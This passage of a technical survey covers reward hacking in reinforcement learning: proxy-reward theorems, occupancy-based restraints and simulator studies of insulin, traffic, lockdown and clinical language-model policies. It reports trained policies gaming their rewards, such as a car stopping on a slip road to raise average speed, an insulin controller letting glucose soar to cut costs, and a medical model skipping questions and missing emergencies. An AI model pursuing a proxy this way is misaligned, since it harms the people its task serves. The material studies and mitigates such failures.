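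The average error is still useful for a policy that behaves much as the old one did. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma that replaces the worst-case dynamics error with the error under the policy that collected the data, and adds a term for how far the new policy diverges from the old one. Likewise, testing predicted rewards on old data supports a new policy only to the extent that the new policy keeps to situations that were common in that data.

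### The best-looking option

Smith and Winkler showed in *The optimizer's curse* (2006) that the option a model rates highest should, on average, turn out worse than its estimate, even if the model's estimates are unbiased. Picking the highest estimate favours options that the model happened to overestimate.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate when all the actions are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. John D. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n such errors as 3.078σ for n = 10 and 5.015σ for n = 100. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the highest prediction exceeds the true value by half the gap on average, or about 1.54σ and 2.51σ. The table also includes errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, for which the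 expected maximum is ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

| Number of equally good actions | Expected overrating of the best-looking one, normal errors | Same, errors spread evenly between −ε and ε |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.33ε |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 0.50ε |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.82ε |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 0.98ε |

With a hundred options, the prediction error for the chosen action is nearly always close to the maximum, ε. A search over many actions tends to select one with an error near ε, so the worst-case bound can be realistic even when most errors are much smaller.

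If the actions are equally good, it doesn't matter which one is picked, and only the forecast is wrong. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the choice is wrong too. A program can stop and receive 0, or move to a state with many actions whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. If there are ten actions and the program has tried each once, the best one will appear to give a reward of about 1.44, so moving on looks much better than stopping, although it loses 0.1 on average.

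The figures in the table are somewhat pessimistic for a neural network because they assume independent errors, and a network tends to make similar errors for similar actions. But in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove a minimum overestimate that holds however the errors are related. If m equally good actions have errors that average zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and a typical error of 0.3, that is 0.1. Clear differences between the options reduce the overestimate more than related errors do. In simulations from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

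### How repeated maximising spreads the error

A controller doesn't choose once. In Q-learning, a common way of training a critic, each update moves an estimate towards this target:

target = reward + γ × (highest estimated value among the next actions)

If the estimates contain noise with standard deviation σ and there are ten equally good next actions, the critic's target is too high by γ × 1.54σ on average. This excess passes back to earlier steps like any other error in the target, and each step adds another γ × 1.54σ. When fresh noise enters at every update, the overestimate b settles where b = γ(b + 1.54σ). At γ = 0.99, b is about 152σ, a hundred times the effect of a single choice.

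*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind. With zero-mean random noise inside the maximum, the learned values settled above the best achievable values. When the target used the average over the policy's own actions instead of the maximum, the noise had very little effect.

Fixed errors in a reward model have much the same effect. Suppose that in every state ten equally good actions have independent, normally distributed prediction errors with standard deviation 0.01, and that the choice of action doesn't affect the next state. If a policy always takes the action with the highest predicted reward, the predictions overstate its reward by an average of 0.0154 per step, or 1.54 in total. This is more than the 1 unit that the uniform bound allows for ε = 0.01, because normal errors sometimes exceed their standard deviation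 and the policy favors actions with large positive errors.

Overestimating the value of all actions by the same amount does not change their ranking. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that in practice the overestimate differs between states, so the critic's updates spread wrong information about which states are worth reaching. They compared estimated with achieved values in Atari video games and found that an ordinary Q-learning network's estimates were consistently too high. In two games, its scores fell when the overestimates began. Double Q-learning, their solution, uses one network to choose the next action and another to estimate its value, so an error that made an action look attractive is less likely to inflate its estimate too. This made the estimates more accurate and the policies better.

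This remedy works against noise that differs between the two networks. If both learn from the same reward model, the network that selects actions and the network that evaluates them will both overvalue actions whose rewards the model predicts too high. Separating them properly would require two reward models trained on separate data.

How bad the selection effect can get depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose the proxy is the sum of a true value and an independent error, both following a standard normal distribution. An option that scores 4 on the proxy has an expected true value of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3, so raising the proxy keeps helping. If the error has a long tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, an extreme score is almost always due to an extreme error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with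 an application to value alignment*, connect this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, and that with long tails further optimisation can become useless or even harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, and includes a case in which the expected true value falls towards zero, the lowest value possible there, as the proxy rises.

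### What a correlated proxy guarantees

Designers seldom know a proxy reward's largest error or the shape of the error's tail, but they more often know that the proxy tends to be high when the true reward is high. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base a theorem on this correlation. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a base policy, such as clinicians' present practice. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

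The theorem puts a floor under the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

- The true gain is the new policy's average true reward per step (with later steps discounted) minus the base policy's. Its unit is the standard deviation of the true reward over the base policy's states and actions.
- The proxy gain is the same difference for the proxy, in standard deviations of the proxy. Designers can measure it.
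- The factor 1 − ρ² is the share of the proxy's variation that the true reward does not account for. At ρ = 0.9 it is 0.19.
- The chi-squared divergence χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures, that is, how often each visits every combination of state and action. Divide the new frequency by the old one, average this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1.

If the new policy behaves the same as the base policy, χ² is 0. If it does only half of what the base policy did, but twice as often, the ratio is 2 for everything it does and χ² is 1. If it does only a fifth, five times as often, χ² is 4. A policy that settled in the misjudged 0.1% of states from the earlier example would have a χ² of 999.

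The proof starts by putting both rewards on a common scale and subtracting ρ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance 1 − ρ² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − ρ²) × χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must have come from the true reward.

With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of 0.5 and χ² = 1, the square root is √0.19 ≈ 0.436, and the floor is (0.5 − 0.436)/0.9 ≈ 0.07. With χ² = 4, the square root is 0.872 and the floor falls to −0.41. The proxy and its measured improvement are the same in both cases, but the second floor no longer guarantees a true improvement because the new policy is further from the old one.

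A negative floor doesn't mean that the policy does harm. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true reward that is still consistent with the known correlation, which gives a slightly higher floor:

true gain ≥ ρ × proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

Replacing the minus sign in front of the first square root with a plus gives the best case, by the same reasoning.

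| χ² | Floor from Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.83 |
| 4 | −0.41 | −0.39 | +1.29 |

At χ² = 4, the designer therefore knows only that the true reward changed by somewhere between −0.39 and +1.29 standard deviations. Guaranteeing any improvement at this χ² with a proxy gain of 0.5 would require a correlation of about 0.97, which few medical proxies approach. The correlation was 0.84 in the one patient whose beta power tracked slowness of movement unusually well. Even if that correlation held across everything a base policy does, a controller with a χ² of 1 would need a proxy gain of more than 0.54 for the theorem to guarantee any benefit.

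Both floors hold only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never did. The correlation gives no information about behavior outside the base policy's range, where Liu, Sun and Zheng note that the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. The floors therefore don't apply to a controller that tries treatments the base policy never used. The designer also has to know ρ, which requires some measurements of the true reward under the base policy.

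Laidlaw and colleagues turn the theorem into a training method that maximises the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The penalty applies to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its actions, because a slight change in dosing, repeated every hour, can take a patient's glucose to levels it never reached before. They prove that almost no penalty on differences in actions alone can give a comparable guarantee. However, for any correlation below 1, they construct a problem in which a better policy exists but the guaranteed improvement never rises above zero, so a designer who insisted on a guarantee would keep the base policy.

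### Why optimising a proxy first helps and then hurts

The true reward often rises for a while during training before it falls. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this pattern with geometry. They treat each policy's occupancy measure, a list of numbers, as the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far along that direction its point lies. Optimising a reward means moving as far as possible in its direction without leaving the solid.

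A two-dimensional version can be drawn as a map, with the proxy pointing due east and the true reward pointing 60 degrees north of east. A policy that starts in the middle and moves east gains 1 unit of proxy and 0.5 units of true reward for each unit of distance, until it reaches a wall. The walls exist because frequencies can't be negative, so a policy that never takes some action in some state can't take it any less often.

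Suppose the wall runs from north-west to south-east. The only way to get further east is to slide along it to the south-east. Each unit of distance now adds 0.71 to the proxy but subtracts 0.26 from the true reward. Neither reward has changed direction, but the policy has already made the improvements that raise both, and any further gain in the proxy lowers the true reward.

The map also shows when to stop. Let θ be the largest possible angle between the true reward and the proxy, and let α be the angle between the policy's path and the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of α + θ from the path. It still rises as long as α + θ is below 90 degrees, or equivalently, cos α is greater than sin θ. If the proxy has length 1, cos α is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as this gain drops below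 sin θ.

With θ = 60 degrees, the threshold is 0.87. The eastward leg gains 1 per unit, which is above the threshold, but the slide along the wall gains only 0.71, so training should end at the wall. If the true reward were at most 30 degrees from the proxy, the threshold would be 0.5 and the slide would be safe.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial problems such as grids, trees and randomly generated environments, with 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Stopping by the rule prevented the fall every time, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss is so large because the rule ends training as soon as any reward within the angle θ would start to fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising.

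The 19.3% depends on how the researchers generated their pairs of rewards, so it can't be used to estimate how often a medical controller would go wrong. A fall in true reward from its peak is also not always reward hacking in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues, since the policy may still beat the base policy. The larger obstacle to using the rule is estimating θ, which takes either true rewards or a well-founded view of the reward model's accuracy. If the real angle is greater than the designer assumed, the protection can fail completely.

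### Reward errors that change nothing

A large error can be harmless if it leaves the ranking of the policies unchanged. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the ranking, as with the doubled rewards in SEA-DBS. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step also preserves it, provided the policy can't change the length of an episode.

A less obvious case is potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and add this to the reward for moving from one state to the next:

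bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Over a whole run, the bonuses cancel except for −Φ(starting state). Each later state's Φ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and the discounting makes the two amounts equal. The remaining term is the same for every policy, so the best policy does not change.

For example, let Φ be 10 when glucose is in range and 0 when it is low, with γ = 0.99. Recovering from a low adds 9.9 to the reward, staying in range subtracts 0.1 per step, and dropping out of range subtracts 10. If a controller lets glucose recover and then drop again on the next step, the discounted total is 9.9 − 0.99 × 10 = 0. Without the penalty for dropping out of range, the bonus of 9.9 would reward a controller for causing lows in order to correct them. Both versions add errors of about 10 points to single steps, so the size of an error does not reliably show how much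 harm it does.

Laidlaw and colleagues cite an earlier result that a proxy is safe from hacking under all circumstances only if it equals the true reward up to scaling. A reward model is unlikely to meet that condition by accident, so in practice safety has to come from limits on what the policy can do.

### When wrong rewards still produce good policies

Some offline methods are designed to impose such limits by penalising actions that lead to situations their training records don't cover. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave these methods wrong rewards: zero for every step, random numbers, or the true reward with its sign reversed. They trained about 16,000 controllers with five algorithms on simulated robots. One task was to make a one-legged robot hop forwards as fast as possible without falling over. Policies trained on the wrong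 rewards often did much better than the policy that had produced the data, and in a few cases better than policies trained on the true reward.

Each recording stopped when the robot fell, so the long recordings were mostly the good ones. A cautious algorithm avoids states after which the data run out, and in these data that meant avoiding falls. The reward hardly mattered because nearly every way of staying within the recorded data was a good way to hop. The same effect may partly explain Yu and colleagues' success with zeros in place of missing rewards.

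Li and colleagues prove that a policy trained on wrong rewards can still perform well under three conditions. The algorithm must be cautious enough, the records must include the states and actions of an optimal policy, and policies that stay within the records must be good even when they follow the wrong reward. They call the last condition positive data bias.

In their experiments with a running robot called halfcheetah, where all recordings had the same length, policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitating the data. When the recordings ranged from poor to expert, performance got worse the further the reward was from the true one. More varied recordings also made the correct reward more important, because they left more ways of staying within the data. A designer with an accurate reward therefore benefits from diverse recordings, while one with a doubtful reward may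 be safer with a narrow set of good ones. The algorithm mattered too, and one popular method, CQL, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on every data set for a two-legged walking robot.

Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a routine control, to show how much of a policy's performance comes from the reward and how much from the records.

They also warn that the bias in the records can run against what the user wants, and then even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour. Hospital data could easily have this problem. The hopping robot's recording ended early only when something had gone wrong, but a patient's record may end early because the patient died or recovered and went home. A cautious algorithm that treated both endings as failures would steer away from the treatments that got people home sooner.

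## Simulator experiments in which the true reward is known

Researchers can rerun a simulated patient with a different dose to see whether it would have worked better, which a hospital can't do with a real patient. A simulator can also compute the true reward without giving it to the policy during training, so researchers can train a policy on a proxy or learned reward and then score it on the true one.

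### What this design can establish

If two policies learn in the same simulator, with the same algorithm and starting point, and only their training rewards differ, a consistent gap between their scores on the true reward must come from that difference. Hospital records rarely allow such a clear causal conclusion. However, the true reward is only a formula that researchers chose to represent what a designer wants, and a doctor could disagree with it.

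These experiments can't show how often proxies fail in practice, because researchers choose tasks in which they do fail. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose theorem on correlated proxies gives a lower bound on the true gain, took their glucose, traffic and pandemic tasks from an earlier study of reward hacking. Because they needed failures to test their remedy on, they also tuned the training settings so that a policy trained without restraint would exploit the proxy, and it did in every task.

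### An insulin controller trained to save money

The glucose task uses SimGlucose, a version of the UVA/Padova simulator in which a policy reads a virtual patient's glucose and gives insulin. The proxy rewards low treatment costs. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk called the Magni risk, with a minus sign so that higher is better. Emerson, James and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, give its formula for a glucose value g in mg/dL:

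risk = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln g)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

The risk is almost zero at a glucose of 140 mg/dL and rises as glucose moves above or below that level. It is about 38 at 60 mg/dL and about 10 at 215 mg/dL, although GUIDE's formula penalises these two glucose levels equally.

The base policy is a neural network that imitates a conventional PID controller, which sets the dose based on how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Under the base policy, lower costs tend to go with lower health risk, so the proxy meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a correlated proxy.

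They trained policies on the cost, both with and without restraints that keep a policy close to the base policy. The table gives the median true score, in thousands, of five training runs.

| Policy | True score | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | 0.0 |
| Trained on cost, no restraint | −599.0 | 1.6 |
| Trained on cost, best action-by-action restraint | −73.4 | 8.3 |
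| Trained on cost, best occupancy-based restraint | −47.6 | 0.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | 0.8 |

Unrestrained training on the proxy made the true score about eight times worse than the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) lists 5,760 steps per run for this task. If the score is a plain sum over those steps, the policy lost about 104 points per step, the penalty for a constant glucose of roughly 590 mg/dL. The same algorithm reached −43.4 when it trained on the true reward, so neither the simulator nor the algorithm can explain the failure.

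### Why staying close action by action failed

An action-by-action restraint compares the doses the trained policy and the base policy would give in the same state and penalises the difference. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy saves money at each step and receives only a small penalty, while glucose drifts upwards. Laidlaw and colleagues plot a policy whose doses stayed close to the base policy's, although typical glucose levels under it were far outside the healthy range.

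Once glucose has drifted to 400, the penalty compares the policy's dose with the dose the base policy would give at 400. It doesn't account for how rarely the base policy would let glucose get that high. A stronger penalty prevents the drift only by making the policy copy the base policy, so the best result, −73.4, is no better than the base policy's own score.

An occupancy-based restraint penalises the drift itself. Nobody can calculate exactly how often a policy reaches each situation in a large simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the frequencies during training:

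1. They run the current policy and the base policy and collect the states and actions of both.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell which policy each example came from. Its output gives an estimate of how much more often the current policy reaches that situation than the base policy does.
3. The program subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward in proportion to this ratio, and the policy trains on the result.

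If the current policy reaches a situation 1,000 times as often as the base policy, the penalty is 1,000 times what it would be if both reached it equally often. An alternative called KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio, which is 6.9 here, so it penalizes extreme departures much less. In the glucose task, the choice made little difference (−47.6 against −48.9).

The best restrained policy recovered 86% of the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward. That figure is optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths of restraint and reported the one with the best true score, a choice designers can't make when they have only a proxy.

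Training with restraint improved both savings and safety. When Liu, Sun and Zheng reran the method, the proxy score improved from −118 to −68 and the true score from −79.7 to −49.7 thousand. The base policy evidently left room for changes that were both cheaper and healthier, and the restraint limited training to such changes.

### Speed on a motorway and the politics of a lockdown

In the traffic task, a few self-driving cars join human drivers where a slip road meets a motorway. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward mainly reflects journey times. Unrestrained training produced a car that stopped permanently on the slip road. Motorway traffic no longer had to let cars merge, so average speed rose while the cars behind the stopped car waited indefinitely. The true score fell from −2.28 thousand to −57.38 thousand.

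The best occupancy-based restraint reached −1.15, close to the −0.93 of a policy trained on the true reward. Action-by-action restraint did nearly as well here, at −1.29, so it doesn't always fail as it did with glucose. One occupancy-based version, which used KL divergence on states alone, was unreliable. Its median was −1.34, but its standard deviation was 22.6, so at least one of its five runs must have gone badly wrong.

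In the pandemic task, a policy sets the level of lockdown in a simulated population. The proxy reward leaves out the political cost of restrictions, and a policy trained on it kept strict lockdowns even when infections were low. Its true score was −29.57, compared with −12.26 for a base policy that imitated a mixture of real and hand-designed government strategies.

Restraint helped much less in this task. The best restrained policy scored −10.24, closing only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, which scored −2.65. This is probably because staying close to past governments' behaviour limits the damage from ignoring political cost but gives the policy little information about how to reduce it.

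### Do learned rewards fail in the same way?

Researchers wrote all three of these proxies by hand, so the experiments test what happens when a designer picks the wrong quantity, not when a reward model makes prediction errors.

A proof by Laidlaw and colleagues gives reason to expect similar trouble from learned rewards. It shows that, on the base policy's behaviour, a reward model whose mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance has a correlation of at least 1 − ε with the true reward. A model with an error of 10% of the variance therefore has a correlation of at least 0.9, but like treatment cost it can still be badly wrong on other behaviour.

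Laidlaw and colleagues also ran a non-medical experiment with a learned reward. A small reward model, trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers, supplied the rewards for training a chatbot. A reward model over 100 times larger served as the true reward. Training without restraint lowered the true score from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with the best restraint raised it to 16.94. The "true" reward was also a learned model, and they found that a policy could exploit it too with enough training.

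Averaging several reward models, a popular defence, achieved little in the same task. Liu, Sun and Zheng averaged five small models with the same design and training data but different random seeds, so the models probably shared many of their errors. The true score rose from 15.97 to 16.12, while occupancy-based restraint with a single reward model reached 16.51.

A learned reward can also work for one policy and fail for another. When a reward model and a policy are trained together, the model only has to be accurate for what that policy does at each stage. A new policy starts with different behaviour and may reach situations that the reward model was not trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues cite 2023 papers by McKinney and colleagues and by Tien and colleagues for the finding that learned rewards often fail outside the behaviour seen in training. Training a new policy from scratch on the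 finished reward model is therefore a much harder test than checking the policy trained alongside it.

### Insulin doses from simulated patient preferences

Emerson and colleagues tested a learned reward for insulin dosing in a system called PAINT. A patient labels an old glucose record by drawing a line beneath it, between −1 and +1, to show how close each moment was to what they wanted. A reward model trained on about three weeks of these labels then scores about six months of records, and the controller learns offline from the scored records.

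In these experiments, formulas rather than patients' drawings supplied the labels for three virtual patients (an adult, an adolescent and a child). PAINT's average score on the Magni risk was 9% better than a PID controller's when the labels described a target glucose level, and 17% better when they described a broader goal (more time in range, fewer lows or steadier glucose), though it was slightly worse for the goal of fewer lows.

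The learned reward was not the only reason the controller did well. Before using any labels, the controller was trained on the Magni risk, the same formula later used to evaluate it. A penalty then kept its doses close to those of the resulting safe policy. This kind of action-by-action restraint failed when the proxy was treatment cost. It may have worked here partly because the labels were mostly consistent with good glucose control.

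The tests with wrong labels support the same conclusion. Emerson and colleagues reversed the sign of some of the labels, so that the reward model learned to give high rewards to what the patient disliked. The controller still performed well with 80% of the labels reversed, and deteriorated significantly only when all of them were. This is reassuring for a patient who makes mistakes, but a controller that does well on mostly reversed labels can't owe its performance to an accurate reward model. Emerson and colleagues attribute the effect to the caution of offline learning, citing Li and colleagues' work on policies trained with wrong rewards.

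In another test, the labels rewarded larger doses in the two hours before regular meals, as an experienced patient might advise. The trained controller gave more insulin after meals instead, and time in range after meals rose from 33% to 44%. It probably learned this because the controller that produced the records varied its doses twice as much after meals, so the data contained more information about dosing in that period. A developer who looked only at the glucose results would have wrongly concluded that the policy had learned to give larger doses before meals.

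### Repairing the proxy with feedback

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the hand-written proxy and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and run both that policy and the base policy. A judge picks the better run from each pair of complete runs, one from each policy. A network then adjusts the correction so that the preferred run earns the higher total reward.

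If the proxy ranks a pair of runs wrongly, the network can correct the order by raising the better run's reward or lowering the worse run's. The method favours lowering, on the assumption that most reward hacking exploits behaviour that the proxy overrates. It also discourages changes where the proxy already ranks pairs as the judge does. Both preferences fade over the rounds, so the method can still correct a proxy that underrates good behaviour, such as treatment cost, which penalises some of the spending that keeps patients healthy.

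The experiments tested reward repair on the glucose, traffic and pandemic tasks and on a small grid world, with three training runs per method. The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the base policy in all four. None of the competing methods, which included learning a reward from scratch and occupancy-based restraint on the unrepaired proxy, did better at any point after the first round of feedback. In every task except traffic, reward repair beat each competitor by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. It also did well with a randomly initialised policy in place of the base policy. Restraint can't do well in that case, because it keeps the new policy close to the base policy even when the base policy is bad.

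New policies also trained reliably on the repaired rewards from new random seeds. With longer training, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually got worse in the glucose task. A designer without access to the true reward would need some other way to know when to stop training.

Expert judgements would have been prohibitively expensive, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated judgements from the true reward, with some random error. In the glucose task, each judgement compares two runs of 5,760 steps, and a doctor might struggle to say which was better overall. Their proof that the final policy is at least as good as the base policy assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and who measures each run against the best that could have been done, but the simulated judge met neither condition.

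### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng avoid the need for feedback by turning their worst-case formula into a training objective. The designer must supply the correlation, and in the glucose task the result depended heavily on it. The base policy's true score in these runs was −79.7 thousand.

| Assumed correlation | True score (thousands) | Estimated worst case |
|---|---|---|
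| 0.1 | −169.3 | −318.0 |
| 0.3 | −118.3 | −139.5 |
| 0.5 | −125.1 | −126.4 |
| 0.6 | −95.9 | −84.7 |
| 0.7 | −51.7 | −18.8 |
| 0.8 | −33.3 | −11.3 |
| 0.9 | −48.2 | −1.7 |

At every assumed correlation up to 0.6, the trained policy did worse than the base policy. This is odd, since assuming a weaker correlation should make a policy more cautious, and the most cautious choice is to copy the base policy. The last column suggests that the training was at fault. It uses a scale on which the base policy scores exactly 0, so perfect training would never return a policy with a worst case below 0. All of these policies fall below 0, so the training failed to find the best policy by its own measure, and none of them is guaranteed to beat the base policy. Errors in the discriminator are a likely cause, because the method uses it to measure how far a policy has strayed. Liu, Sun and Zheng acknowledge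 that the discriminator may miss rare situations in this task.

They chose among the settings by the estimated worst case, without looking at the true score. This led them to choose 0.9, which produced a policy that clearly beat the base policy but was not the best in the table. This is a more realistic test than using the true score to choose the strength of a restraint.

The new method improves on ordinary occupancy-based restraint almost entirely in the worst case. With the correlation set to 0.9, its estimated worst case for glucose was −1.7, against −255 for the older method at the corresponding strength. Their true rewards were nearly equal, at −48.2 and −48.3 thousand, once the older method had an equally well-trained discriminator. In the traffic task, the new method scored −750, better than the base policy's −1,004 but worse than the older method's −666. The new method therefore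 gives some protection against an unusually bad mismatch between proxy and goal, but may do worse than the older method when the mismatch is ordinary.

Training time on a single graphics card also rose, from about 7 to 37 hours for the glucose task, from 5 to 10 for traffic and from 14 to 19 for the pandemic task. Most of the extra time went on training the discriminator more thoroughly.

### When the outcome itself is the reward

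All these remedies assume that the true reward would produce a good policy if only the designer could use it. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tested a case in which it could be used. They trained MedGemma-4B, a medical language model, on three artificial tasks: reviewing a request for more medication, investigating chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting the dose of a blood thinner. The model starts with an incomplete case, asks for findings one at a time, and then commits to an action. Its reward is:

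reward = value of the action for the patient's hidden condition − 0.03 × number of questions

So an action worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81. Murphy and Saenz scored the finished models with the same formula, so a model trained only on this outcome was trained on exactly what the test measured.

Outcome-only training often raised the average score while making the model's procedure worse. Some models ended up asking a single question, and some missed rare emergencies. Averaging partly explains this, because only 2 of the 60 test cases for chest and abdominal pain were high-risk. If a model failed both and lost 0.9 points on each, its average would fall by 2 × 0.9 / 60 = 0.03. This equals the penalty for one question, so the model could make up the loss by asking one fewer question per case.

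The alternative to outcome-only training was to give credit during training for each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. The simulator's probabilities are known, so the program could calculate this reduction exactly, without a reward model. In the chest and abdominal pain task, this credit improved the score on new cases across three training runs and avoided the collapse on high-risk cases seen in outcome-only training. The test score did not include the credit, so the models must have improved at the original task.

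In the blood thinner task, too little credit led the model to ask too few questions, and too much led it to ask more than it needed. A variant that trained questioning and deciding separately did best on high-risk cases at one point in training, but it lost that advantage by the end and asked too many questions in mild cases. Step-by-step rewards can therefore distort a policy even when each one is calculated correctly.

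Even after a model had learned from good examples to gather information carefully, reinforcement learning raised its average score by making it ask fewer questions, and its performance on high-risk cases fell.

Murphy and Saenz acknowledge the limits of this evidence. The cases are synthetic, every finding is a reliable yes or no, and they chose the values of the actions themselves rather than estimating real harm. They regard the work as a study of how rewards shape learning, not as evidence about whether any of the models is fit for patient care. Most results outside the main comparison come from a single training run. The most important result depends on the two high-risk cases in the main test set, so a change in one of them changes half of that result.

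## How errors grow when a policy trains inside a learned simulator

People wrote the rules of the simulators in the insulin, traffic and lockdown experiments, but a learned simulator uses a network's predictions. Because each prediction is the input for the next, an early mistake in a rollout affects every later prediction. The policy is soon rewarded for states that the real patient or machine would never have reached.

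### How a small error builds up

Suppose a simulator tracks a single quantity, and every step adds 0.1 to its error. The total after 20 steps depends on what the system does with an error that is already there. A cup of tea that starts a degree too warm still ends up at room temperature, so the deviation shrinks. A broom balanced on a fingertip falls faster the further it leans. If a deviation grows or shrinks by a factor a in one step, then:

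new error = a × old error + 0.1

| Steps | Damped (a = 0.9) | Preserved (a = 1) | Amplified (a = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.59 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 2.00 | 5.73 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 4.00 | 44.26 |

The damped error never exceeds 1.0, however long the rollout. The three columns are identical after one step, so a developer who tested only single-step predictions couldn't tell whether a simulator was usable.

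GUIDE's glucose formula shows how these errors affect rewards. Suppose each 0.1 of error represents 1 mg/dL, and the simulator predicts a glucose of 110 mg/dL after 20 steps, which scores about 73 points. If the system damps errors, the real glucose is about 101 and should score 57 points. If the system amplifies them, the real glucose is about 53, which is dangerously low and should receive a penalty of about 120 points.

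The example assumes all the errors have the same sign. Errors with random signs partly cancel, so in the middle column they would typically add up to about 0.45 after 20 steps instead of 2.0.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured how errors grow in a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. One version learned to predict a single step from recorded states. Another trained on its own rollouts, so its training inputs included its own errors. On short stretches of data, the first version was slightly better at predicting one step. Over 368 steps, or about seven seconds, its error was 5.9 times the second version's, and it was larger on all ten recorded episodes when Singh held them out of training.

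### Model exploitation

As with errors in a reward model, training steers the policy towards actions whose outcomes the simulator predicts too favourably. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a large insulin dose leaves glucose at 110, the policy learns to give that dose more often. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. Because training tends to select errors that point in the same favourable direction, the table above is more realistic than the case of random signs.

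In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) observed what looks like exploitation in simulated walking and running robots. They learned a model of each robot from a fixed set of records, trained policies inside it without any safeguard, and scored them in the original physics simulator. For three of the four robots, the score could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. Even so, these policies often did as well as those from the best model-free methods of the time, so exploitation doesn't ruin every policy.

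*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that if policies can vary continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or ranks them all equally. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered.

Small reversals may not matter in practice, so the paper also asks when a model can be wrong by more than a margin m in both directions, with one policy better by more than m in the model and worse by more than m in reality. For rewards between 0 and 1, this can't happen as long as

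1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ × [1 + m + √((1 − m)² + 4m/d)]

where d is the largest share of probability that the model puts on wrong next states. The left side is roughly the number of steps that the policy looks ahead. With m = 1 and d = 0.01, the limit is 11 steps. To look 100 steps ahead with the same margin, the model could misplace only about 0.01% of the probability. The formula builds on the sharper simulation lemma of Lobel and Parr and is just as strict. It treats a predicted glucose of 111 as completely wrong if the true value is 110, so it says little about simulators whose errors are frequent but tiny.

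### Four data sets for a fusion simulator

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold hot plasma in a ring-shaped chamber. Its controller adjusts the voltages of the magnet coils to keep the plasma's current, position and shape on target. In *From Forecasting to Feedback*, Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied whether a simulator that predicts plasma well also trains good controllers. Learned simulators had looked good in both prediction and control, but the team had reason for doubt because on EXL-50U, a Chinese tokamak, the plasma drifted off target after a learned controller took over from a conventional one.

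The experiment used a physics program called FGE in place of the machine. FGE solves equations for the plasma and the coils, and the team had calibrated it against a real discharge. They used it to produce the data for the learned simulators and later to test the policies trained in them.

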